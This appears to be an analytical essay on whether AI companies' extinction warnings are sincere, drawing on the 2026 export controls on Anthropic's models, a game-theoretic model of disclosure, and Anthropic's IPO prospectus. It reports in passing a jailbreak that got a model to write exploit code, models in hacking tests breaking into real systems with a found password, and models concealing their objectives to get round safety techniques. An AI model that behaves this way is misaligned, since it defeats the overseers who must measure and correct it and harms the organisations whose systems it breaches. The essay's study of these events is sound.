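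Kayser-Bril (2026) tells the most detailed version of this story in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In early 2023 politicians negotiating the European Union's AI Act were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together. He suspects they saw that the warnings worked and kept repeating them.

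Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. The catastrophe headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of 10, a borderline significant result, but a larger experiment found no such drop. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing the present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

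This is good evidence that doom headlines don't make individual readers forget about bias or job losses within a few minutes, but Kayser-Bril's argument is about legislators, whose time is scarcer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. A better test would compare the time a parliament spent on present harms before and after a wave of warnings.

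Kayser-Bril's sequence of events also has other possible explanations. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, criticizes the distraction argument premise by premise. It suggests that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 caused both the investment boom and the worry about extinction. Even if the worry did increase the hype, that need not reduce action on present harms. The analysis does accept that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from those harms.

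If the warnings were mainly meant to distract, the companies with the most existing harms to answer for should warn loudest. Meta does not fit that prediction. Kayser-Bril reports that when plaintiffs accused Meta and YouTube of designing addictive products, the companies' experts told the court in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak. Lennard's point about timing can also be used against the distraction argument, because by September 2026 executives had been warning of extinction for more than three years, and opposition to data centres and classroom AI had grown anyway.

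### Rules that rivals can't afford

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. A warning could lead to it because a rule often costs small and large companies about the same to follow. A safety rule that costs $10 million a year would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $20 million, but less than 0.2% of the revenue of one that brings in $7 billion. A large company might therefore welcome strict rules and exaggerate the danger to get them.

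David Sacks made this charge on his podcast in 2023, before he joined the Trump administration, and later accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy based on fear. As a senator in 2024, JD Vance similarly worried that hasty rules would entrench existing technology companies (Kahn, 2026, *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*).

Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to crush start-ups by citing its support for California's SB 53. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei writes that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold. A company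 trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to ask the legislature to exempt them, so SB 53 is strong evidence against the simplest form of the charge.

A law that requires every company to do what one company already does adds almost no burden for that company. Anthropic had been publishing its safety policy since 2023, so its support for SB 53 is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is. In the same statement, Amodei also argues for keeping American chips out of Chinese data centres, which might well reduce the danger he describes and would certainly hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. He adds that Anthropic has given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. That is better evidence that he is sincere about China than that he is sincere in his forecasts of catastrophe.

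Other companies seek favourable treatment by arguing for weaker rules. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for ways in which the industry bends regulation in its favour, and found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires a light touch. The study describes press coverage and doesn't measure how much capture takes place, but it suggests that companies usually want weaker rules and argue for them by talking about the costs of regulation rather than the dangers of AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to set up a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Sacks's theory may describe a strategy open to Anthropic, but it doesn't describe the industry well.

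### Recruiting staff

Few people can train the most advanced models, and they can choose among employers that all pay very well. A company that takes AI's dangers seriously may appeal to researchers who worry about them. Kahn reports that Anthropic's employees and recruits approve of its refusal to flatter the White House. Brendan Steinhauser, whose right-leaning lobbying group supports AI regulation, told Kahn that Anthropic might alienate its staff if it changed its stance.

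Others in Washington seem to take this motive for granted. In a message to staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei complained that the Pentagon and the contractor Palantir had assumed Anthropic only needed some "safety theater" to satisfy its employees. He denied this and later apologised for the message's tone.

The evidence for the recruiting motive is mostly such testimony, and it concerns Anthropic's general reputation more than its forecasts. A direct test would compare what a company tells applicants with what it tells customers. If the warnings are mainly for recruiting, they should be starker in what it tells applicants.

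A company that didn't mean its warnings would probably lose the employees those warnings attracted, because employees see the models and hear the internal arguments. Sincere bias is a likelier distortion than pretense, since worried people are more likely to apply. When Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic employees say that colleagues share their fears, this is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

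### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, to defend their own systems. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy was worried that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get round their safeguards with unusual prompts.

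On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an order under its export-control powers, which it normally uses to restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

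Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every other model it tested could write the same code. More than 100 independent security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, partly on the same grounds. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

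Many people blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the order. An unnamed official told Politico that a company can't announce that its product might destroy the world and then expect the government to stay out of it. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), accused Anthropic of begging for government intervention.

The Financial Times counted how often Anthropic and OpenAI used words related to risk, regulation and safety in their statements, social media posts and articles that year. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, Anthropic and Amodei used such words 5 times per 1,000 words, and OpenAI and Altman 0.6 times.

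The count shows that Anthropic talked about these subjects much more than OpenAI. It doesn't show that Anthropic was more alarmed, because "our safeguards are strong" and "we oppose this regulation" also use the counted words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so the danger of the companies' models can't explain an eightfold difference in vocabulary. Most of the difference must come from the companies themselves, through their beliefs, brands or politics, but it doesn't show which company is closer to the truth.

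The warnings probably didn't cause the order by themselves. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials mainly blame Amazon's report and Anthropic's failure to take it seriously. They had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had let a foreign telecoms company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic withdrew that access without any threat. Relations were already bad. That spring, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it wouldn't sign a contract without explicit bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Amodei blamed the hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump.

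OpenAI's experience also suggests that a model's abilities mattered more than what its developer said about risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, although OpenAI had said far less about risk than Anthropic. But Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately, rather than a request. Its warnings could explain the harsher treatment, and so could politics, since OpenAI's Brockman had become the largest single donor to Trump's main political fund. With only two companies to compare, nobody can separate the two explanations.

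### Customers and courts

A company that can't keep its product on sale loses customers' trust, whatever the reason. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," a Deutsche Bank strategist said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Axios predicted that businesses would spread their spending across several suppliers, limiting growth at Anthropic and OpenAI shortly before they sold shares to the public. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) thought that lifting the controls could not undo the damage. European companies were especially wary, and more American ones were discussing open models they could run themselves, the best of which are Chinese.

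These losses followed from the government's order. It is less clear whether customers mind the warnings themselves. After the quarrel with the Pentagon, many people dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude, so Anthropic's reputation for caution can also bring in business. The June losses were also smaller than they looked. Axios points out that the order cut short an introductory two-week period in which Anthropic was letting subscribers use the expensive new models at a subsidised price.

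Caution also makes a developer's ongoing business harder. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this hurts it with customers. It also set its filters so strictly that they blocked many harmless requests. After the controls, it promised the government earlier access to new models, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant share of computing power. Any large developer might have to do some of this eventually, but Anthropic was under pressure to do it quickly.

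Warnings could also hurt a company in court. Someone suing for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer that has published an essay predicting the harm will struggle to deny that it was. The same essay could help the defence if it shows that the company gave customers fair warning. The legal burden that arrived in June, however, was compliance. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish the nationality of AI users.

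### Scott Alexander's three replies

Alexander rejects the stories of a corporate plot, arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Surveys of AI researchers, most of them academics, support his claim about outsiders, so a salary from an AI company isn't needed to explain the belief. But sceptics can accept this and still suspect the companies of publicising only the sincere beliefs that are profitable. A company's executives could sincerely fear both extinction and the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers, but give speeches only about extinction.

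The evidence that a leader's worry came before his commercial interest is best for Amodei. In 2013, when he didn't yet work in technology and had nothing to sell, he debated at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate. He may exaggerate now, but it is very hard to argue that he invented the worry to market Claude.

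His early statements show some foresight, since the race he feared in 2017 has happened, with his own company among the leaders. But they don't show that he is right about the danger. His views on extinction remain untested, and holding an opinion for 13 years doesn't make it more accurate.

People can also come to lead AI companies because they sincerely believe AI is dangerous. Suppose that in 2013, 100 out of 1,000 talented engineers thought AI might end humanity. Anyone who thinks AI could be that powerful also has a good reason to build a career on it, so suppose that 20% of these 100 later led AI companies, compared with 1% of the other 900. The companies would then have 20 worried leaders and 9 unworried ones. That means 69% of the leaders would be worried, compared with 10% of the original engineers, even if no new evidence of danger had appeared and nobody was lying. Investors would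 strengthen the effect if they preferred founders who promised to change the world.

The June episode is the best evidence for Alexander's point that a plot to sell models by warning about them would defeat itself, because Anthropic ended up unable to sell its best ones. But the plan could have been real and gone wrong. Kahn thinks Anthropic has repeatedly misjudged how far its quarrel with the administration could hurt the business. The plan also may not have failed. *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, another opinion article, in the Washington Examiner, predicts that the industry's wish for clearer rules may lead to mandatory government approval of new models, and says Anthropic wanted this all along.

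Anthropic's later behaviour is more informative. A company that warned purely for profit should have become quieter once warning proved expensive, much as S&P's ratings changed when its source of income changed. Instead, Amodei published his starkest warning yet in September. That suggests the company is sincere, although the July break-ins had given him more to warn about, and Anthropic may have decided that the publicity was worth the risk.

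### Tobacco, oil and nuclear power

Companies that know their products are dangerous have usually denied it. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met to discuss research linking smoking to disease. According to Kayser-Bril, they decided to ask for more evidence, a tactic that other industries copied. Exxon's scientists told its managers about global warming from the late 1970s, and the company later spent years telling the public that the science was uncertain. Birhane and colleagues cite research on how fossil-fuel companies paid for university posts, sat on academic boards and advised on courses. Kayser-Bril writes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe.

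AI developers who warn of extinction are an exception to this pattern. Their admirers can treat the warnings as statements against interest, which are more credible because they harm the speaker. Kayser-Bril instead concludes that the AI industry has found a better way to escape regulation.

Another explanation is that much of AI's danger comes from the same abilities that customers pay for. Causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette more appealing, so tobacco companies had nothing to gain by admitting the danger. Cigarettes were also already killing identifiable people who could sue, whereas developers who warn about future models admit no liability for anything that has happened. When someone accuses a current product of a current harm, AI developers behave much more like cigarette companies, as Meta and YouTube did in court.

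A listener who can't tell whether a warning is candid advice or a sales pitch should give it only modest weight. It's better to judge the warning by what the developer admits in it. "Our model is alarmingly good at hacking" could be an advertisement, but "Our model attacked another company and we didn't notice in time" is close to what a cigarette company would have hidden.

### Which way each kind of claim leans

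A developer's interests push its statements in different directions. The table gives the likely direction for each kind of claim, assuming the company wants to sell its models and stay out of trouble.

| Kind of claim | Likely bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What its models can do | Overstated, except when a regulator is about to act | Anthropic graded many of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found too severely |
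| Danger from future models, or from the whole industry | Uncertain, because it advertises power but invites regulation | Amodei's September essay |
| Danger from the product now on sale | Understated | Anthropic called the June jailbreak minor |
| Its own safeguards | Overstated | Anthropic said in April that its checks would keep it from flooding programmers with reports |
| The rules it wants | Towards rules it already follows and that bind its rivals | Anthropic's support for SB 53 |

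OpenAI has the same interests but seems to weigh them differently. It says little about risk and is on good terms with the administration, so a stark warning from Altman in 2026 would deserve more attention than another from Amodei. For the same reason, Altman's silence is weaker evidence of safety than silence from Amodei would be.

In its post announcing the return of Fable 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, while Fable 5 has no unique ability to attack. It also says that Fable 5's safeguards are the strongest it has ever applied, that the jailbreaks reported so far are minor, and that the government should regulate all frontier developers equally. All of this may be true, but the company would have wanted to say it in any case. Anthropic admits in the same post that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant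 to jailbreaks, and that the new filter blocks more harmless requests than the old one. Those admissions don't help sell Fable 5, so readers can take them closer to face value.

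## What AI developers tell rivals and investors

A developer can't choose who reads its published warnings. Competitors may take a warning as a sign that the developer is ahead of them and speed up their own work. Investors who buy shares can sue if they later learn that the company hid something important.

### A warning as news of progress

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, programmers learned that they had software flaws to fix, and OpenAI learned that Anthropic had a model able to find them. Ding models this problem. A laboratory has tested its AI and found verifiable evidence of a danger. It can publish the evidence so that outsiders can protect themselves, or keep quiet. A rival then decides whether to keep to its schedule or bring forward its next big investment, such as training a new model. The rival can see that a published danger is real, but it doesn't know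 how advanced the laboratory is.

Five quantities determine what happens.

- q is the share of laboratories with such a finding that are advanced, meaning that they have a valuable lead which a fast rival could still close.
- u is the rival's threshold. Speeding up pays only if the chance that the publisher is advanced is at least u.
- b is what a laboratory gains by publishing, both from other people's precautions and from any reward, such as good publicity.
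- K is what it loses if the rival speeds up. An advanced laboratory loses K_H and a less advanced one loses K_L, which is smaller.
- C is the highest possible cost of publishing, which includes checking the finding and removing details that would help attackers. Each laboratory's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.

Let x be the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. A laboratory publishes if b is greater than its publishing cost plus x times K, so:

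share that publish = (b − K × x) / C

Suppose q is 0.6, u is 0.4, K_L is 1, K_H is 2, b is 1.4 and C is 4. Suppose also that laboratories make 1,000 such findings, 600 of them at advanced laboratories. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would publish 35% of their findings. Advanced laboratories would then issue 60% of the warnings, which is above the rival's threshold, so the rival would speed up. If the rival always sped up, no advanced laboratory would publish, because it would gain 1.4 and lose 2 by doing so. The rival would then know that every warning came from a less advanced laboratory, and would stop speeding up.

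The only stable outcome in which laboratories publish lies between these two. The rival speeds up after some warnings, just often enough that 40% of them come from advanced laboratories, which leaves it indifferent. Ding shows that this happens when:

x = b / [K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)]

Here the denominator is 2.8, so x is 0.5 and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. (The rival always speeds up if the formula gives more than 1, and never does if q is no greater than u.) Advanced laboratories publish 10% of their findings and less advanced ones 22.5%, which makes 60 and 90 warnings. The other 850 findings, or 85%, stay unpublished. Unravelling doesn't force laboratories to publish them, because publishing is costly and outsiders can't tell a laboratory that is hiding a finding from one that has none.

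In this model, every warning is true, but laboratories warn of far fewer dangers than they find, and the most advanced laboratories warn the least. The sceptics' advertising theory predicts the reverse. Both effects can influence the same company, because looking advanced attracts investors and provokes rivals.

### Why rewards can bring more warnings and more racing

Suppose that publicity, legal protection or a government payment raises b by 20%, to 1.68. Laboratories now publish 180 warnings instead of 150, and the rival speeds up after 60% of them instead of 50%. That means it speeds up 108 times instead of 75, an increase of 44%. The larger reward tempts more of the advanced laboratories to publish, which would make a warning stronger evidence of progress. But the rival responds by speeding up more often, which deters advanced laboratories until they again account for 40% of warnings.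 An official who checked the warnings would find them as accurate as before and from the same mix of laboratories, and so would not notice that the rival was speeding up more often.

In his own illustration, Ding assumes that a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, because people take precautions, and that an acceleration raises it by 4. Warnings then reduce accidents on balance if the rival speeds up after fewer than three-quarters of them. In the example above, the 150 warnings would prevent 1.5 accidents, while the 180 warnings under the larger reward would prevent only about 1.1. Setting b at 1.05 would prevent the most accidents, 1.7, with about 113 warnings.

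Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce accidents if preventing a shared accident is the laboratory's only reason to publish. Such a laboratory would not publish if it expected the rival's reaction to do more harm than the precautions prevented. The reduction is not guaranteed if the laboratory also receives outside rewards for publishing, or if the warning protects its own customers while the race endangers strangers.

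Forcing every laboratory to publish wouldn't solve the problem either. The rival would see 1,000 warnings, know that 60% came from advanced laboratories, and speed up after every one. With Ding's accident figures, that would cause ten more accidents than if nobody had published. In the model, it works better to let laboratories also report privately to the people who need to take precautions, for a gain of 1.2, slightly less than they get from publishing. Some advanced laboratories then switch to private reports, and the rival speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. The share of findings that laboratories report to somebody rises from 15% to 31%. This result assumes that private reports never leak.

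### What the model depends on

The 85% figure comes from numbers chosen for the example and is not an estimate of what real laboratories hide. The conclusion that some laboratories stay silent for fear of rivals also depends on several assumptions.

Dangerous findings must be good evidence of progress, but they must not frighten the rival too much, because a confirmed danger makes racing riskier for the rival as well. If a finding were alarming enough to raise u from 0.4 to 0.6, the rival would never speed up, and 35% of laboratories of both kinds would publish.

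Ding's model assumes that advanced laboratories have more to lose than others when a rival speeds up. Ding notes that this fails if the lead is too large to close, because news of it would then discourage the rival. The model also assumes that the rival learns about progress only from the warning, but Anthropic published test results alongside the Mythos warning, so OpenAI didn't have to infer progress from the warning alone. The model has one rival making one decision, and everyone in it knows all five numbers. Ding relaxes some of the other assumptions and finds that rewards still raise both warnings and racing when publishing costs follow many other distributions, and when rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up.

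There is little direct evidence that safety warnings make rivals hurry. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave trusted defenders access to its hacking tools. But it had started the programme in February, and Ding accepts that no one can tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's schedule. He also cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In that case OpenAI was reacting to news of progress rather than to a safety warning.

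### Anthropic's prospectus

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file an S-1 form with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the form is a prospectus, which describes the business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026 and published the S-1 on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and that the shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

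The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 in the filing of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The whole Anthropic filing has about 240,000 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of a company's alarm, though. Quantinuum's is almost three-quarters as long as Anthropic's, and hardly anyone considers quantum computers a threat to humanity's survival. The IPO scholar Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Many of Anthropic's are financial or political, such as its commitments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and its dispute with the Pentagon.

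ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage about extinction in full. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says this could happen if developers and users lack appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse the systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. The sentence gives no probability or date.

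Anthropic is much more specific about what its models have already done. Mills reports that four of them got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic adds that it found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

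Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes further admissions by Anthropic. Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline". The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, which a badly behaved model could undermine. Insurers may be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

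The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about extinction himself, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and "only in the passive voice", and treats controlling AI as mostly ordinary engineering. He believes Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal business, and that it understates how much it would pay for safety.

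Mills, by contrast, calls the filing an unusually candid warning and says no company in modern history has gone to such extremes. The assessments concern different parts of the filing, in which Anthropic is candid about events but vague about extinction.

### Why a company lists everything

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contains an important false statement or leaves out something investors needed to know to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can be liable too. If Anthropic's shares fell to 10% below the offer price because of a danger it had hidden, buyers could claim roughly $8 billion. Adding a risk to the prospectus costs almost nothing, so lawyers tend to list every one they can think of.

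Investors learn little about how likely a company thinks a risk is if the company would list that risk in any case. Suppose a company would include a sentence like Anthropic's 95% of the time if its directors thought extinction a serious possibility, and 60% of the time, as a precaution, if they thought the idea absurd. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, so an investor who started out thinking there was a 10% chance that the directors were seriously worried would move to only 15%.

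Anthropic's lawyers may have had little choice about mentioning extinction in the prospectus. If they had left it out, any shareholder who later sued could have quoted Hubinger's September post. The words "within our organization" describe Hubinger's view accurately without making it the company's own. The public warnings made the sentence in the prospectus necessary, so it doesn't count as a second piece of evidence.

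Readers can rely much more on a company's admission that something has gone wrong than on its warning that something might. American courts have allowed lawsuits against companies that described a danger as merely possible when it had already happened. In 2021, for example, an appeals court let investors continue a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly on this ground. So companies try to say when something has already gone wrong. Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Its lawyers would hardly include "have been" if it weren't true.

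Buyers create the opposite pressure, because a company that frightens them gets a lower price for its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value Anthropic's shares lower just because it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the public interest as well as its shareholders'. Alarm also attracts politicians. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei after the filing that the risks needed more scrutiny before the company sold shares to the public. Sacks had already said that the sale should wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

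Both pressures are weaker for extinction than for ordinary risks. An investor who buys a share for $83 can lose at most $83, whether Anthropic goes bankrupt or humanity dies out. The risk of bankruptcy is a reason to buy another company's shares instead, but the risk of extinction isn't, because extinction would make every investment worthless. Nobody would be left to sue, either. A warning of extinction may therefore hurt a company much less than a warning about its debts, and the rise in Anthropic's shares doesn't show that buyers thought extinction unlikely. A catastrophe that people survived would be worse for Anthropic, because survivors could sue it, regulate it or shut it down.

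Chakravorti, who studies AI's harms to third parties, objects that a prospectus covers only what AI could cost shareholders. He searched Anthropic's filing for the 103 AI risks in a register he keeps, which also records who has been harmed. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and no mention of workers losing their skills by using it. A company may leave a harm out of its prospectus because it doesn't expect to pay for it, so the omission is weak evidence that the company thinks the harm unlikely.

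The law also limits what a company may say in public before it sells shares, to stop it from drumming up demand early. Anthropic announced its confidential draft in June in a few factual sentences, with a note that it was not offering anything for sale. Amodei published the September essay while those limits applied. Using the essay to advertise would have been risky, because regulators could have delayed the sale if they had judged it a sales pitch, though a sceptic could argue that a company that can't advertise openly has more reason to advertise through warnings.

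### One company, several audiences

The table shows where the prospectus differs from what Anthropic and its staff have told the general public and customers. The prospectus wording comes from the reports by ABC News, Mills and Nolan, except in the row on AI that builds its successors, which gives Mowshowitz's reading.

| Subject | To the public or customers | To investors | Starker version |
|---|---|---|---|
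| Chance of disaster | Amodei: 10% to 25%. Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade | AI could pose "existential risks", with no number | Public |
| Who is worried | Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe" it | "Concerns have been raised" | Public |
| Keeping very advanced AI under control | Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan for this yet | Abilities may "advance more rapidly" than safety measures | Public |
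| AI that builds its own successors | A possible cause of disaster | Something Anthropic must achieve or lose to its rivals | Public |
| Safeguards on current models | The strongest Anthropic has ever applied | "Incomplete", and possibly out of date | Investors |

The number for Amodei comes from Nolan. Hubinger's words come from The State of AI, a news site. Before the filing, the site noted that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk in public with few consequences, but that its directors and officers would have to sign the prospectus.

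Investors get a milder account of the future in the first four rows and a harsher account of the present in the last. This fits the legal pressures, since an investor who loses money can sue over a flaw the company knew about and hid. Anthropic therefore has good reason to describe the flaws of its present models fully, and anyone judging its current products should give the prospectus more weight than the company's announcements to customers. The two don't contradict each other, since Anthropic also admitted to customers in July that it probably couldn't make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

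The gap over extinction is harder to interpret, partly because the speakers differ. Hubinger was speaking for himself, or for colleagues who agree with him, while the prospectus gives the company's position. Amodei's essays are a closer comparison, since he runs the company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that humanity will soon receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. He makes this stark statement in the first person, and the passages reporters have quoted from the prospectus contain nothing as direct about extinction.

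But Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, made nearly the same complaint about Amodei's essay. He took its central message to be that AI might kill everyone, but that people shouldn't take the idea too seriously or say it too plainly. If he is right, Anthropic softens its language for the public as well as for investors, so the fear of putting off share buyers can't be the whole explanation. Mowshowitz always wants stronger language than Amodei's, though, and would probably find most companies' accounts too mild.

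In a post quoted by DMNews, the safety campaigner Max Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, could cause extinction, while boasting "in private" to investors that working on it was a competitive advantage. Anthropic wasn't hiding this business plan, which Mowshowitz found in its public prospectus. Tegmark has a stronger case that what the company tells the public conflicts with what it tells investors. On the day of his post, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised at the stock exchange that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. But according to Mowshowitz, the company commits itself in the prospectus only to the embedded evaluators and leaves the rest of the slowdown until the whole industry agrees to it.

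These two commitments could be consistent. Anthropic might believe that self-improving AI is dangerous, that rivals will build it anyway, and that the world is safer if Anthropic builds it first. A company that only wanted to win would say the same thing. Readers can't tell from the prospectus which of these describes Anthropic, but it would help if they saw the company delay a finished model while rivals released theirs.

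### OpenAI and SpaceX

Nobody can yet make the same comparison for OpenAI, because it has not made its S-1 public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company submitted the document in June. In September Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026, which The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) presents as a decision to put safety first.

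Waiting to raise money is better evidence that a company means what it says when the wait is expensive, and OpenAI may have been giving up less than it seemed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors showed less interest than OpenAI had hoped in its separate, private fundraising. OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A company that expects a poor price has a reason to delay its IPO whatever it believes about safety. But the news of weak demand came in December, and Altman may not have expected it in September.

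SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok as well as rockets, went public before Anthropic. It warned investors in its filing that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit pictures of people without their consent, spread misinformation and lead regulators to intervene. Grok is already on sale, and customers and governments complain and sue over harms like these. Anthropic's list also includes such harms, and the main difference is that it adds extinction. That may be because the companies hold different beliefs, or because Anthropic's staff had talked publicly about extinction for years and its lawyers had to address it.

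### What a gap between audiences would prove

If a company tells the public that a danger is large and tells investors that it is small, at least one of the messages reflects something besides its beliefs, but the gap doesn't show which. People who suspect marketing will say that investors got the truth because lying to them is illegal, while people who fear extinction will say that the public did because lawyers softened the prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't settle the question because it gives no probability for the danger. A false number would expose the company to lawsuits and an honest one might frighten buyers, so the safest course was to give none, whether the company believed the probability was 20% or 0.1%.

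Comparing what stock analysts told different audiences exposed inconsistencies because those audiences paid attention to different statements. Anthropic's audiences overlap. Newspapers quoted the prospectus to the public within hours, and investors had read Hubinger's post. A company that expects everyone to read all its statements has little to gain from telling people different things. An inconsistency is therefore more surprising, but the lack of one proves little, because lawyers who know that plaintiffs will compare the documents can make them match, whatever the directors believe. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

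Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published six weeks before the filing, jokingly listed risk factors for an AI company. One was that its staff could frighten the public on social media, and might leave if the company stopped them. Anthropic now has to choose between these risks. A stark post by an employee could embarrass the company before November, but now it can also move the share price and be cited in a shareholder's lawsuit.

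That change is a better test than any single document. If Amodei, Hubinger and their colleagues keep giving estimates like last September's, their words don't depend heavily on the share price. If the estimates become vaguer or stop while the models behave no better, the public will have lost information because of legal caution, and the silence would be weak evidence that the danger had shrunk.

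## Academics, critics and former employees

People who distrust a company's warnings because it has shares to sell often turn to academics, critics and former employees. These outsiders don't answer to Anthropic's or OpenAI's lawyers, but they have careers, audiences and sometimes shares of their own to protect.

### What it costs to leave

Former employees who raise a false alarm may be unable to find another job in the industry. Keeping quiet about a real danger does little harm to their reputations, because few people know what they saw. These incentives should lead former employees to say too little, so the ones who speak out attract a lot of attention.

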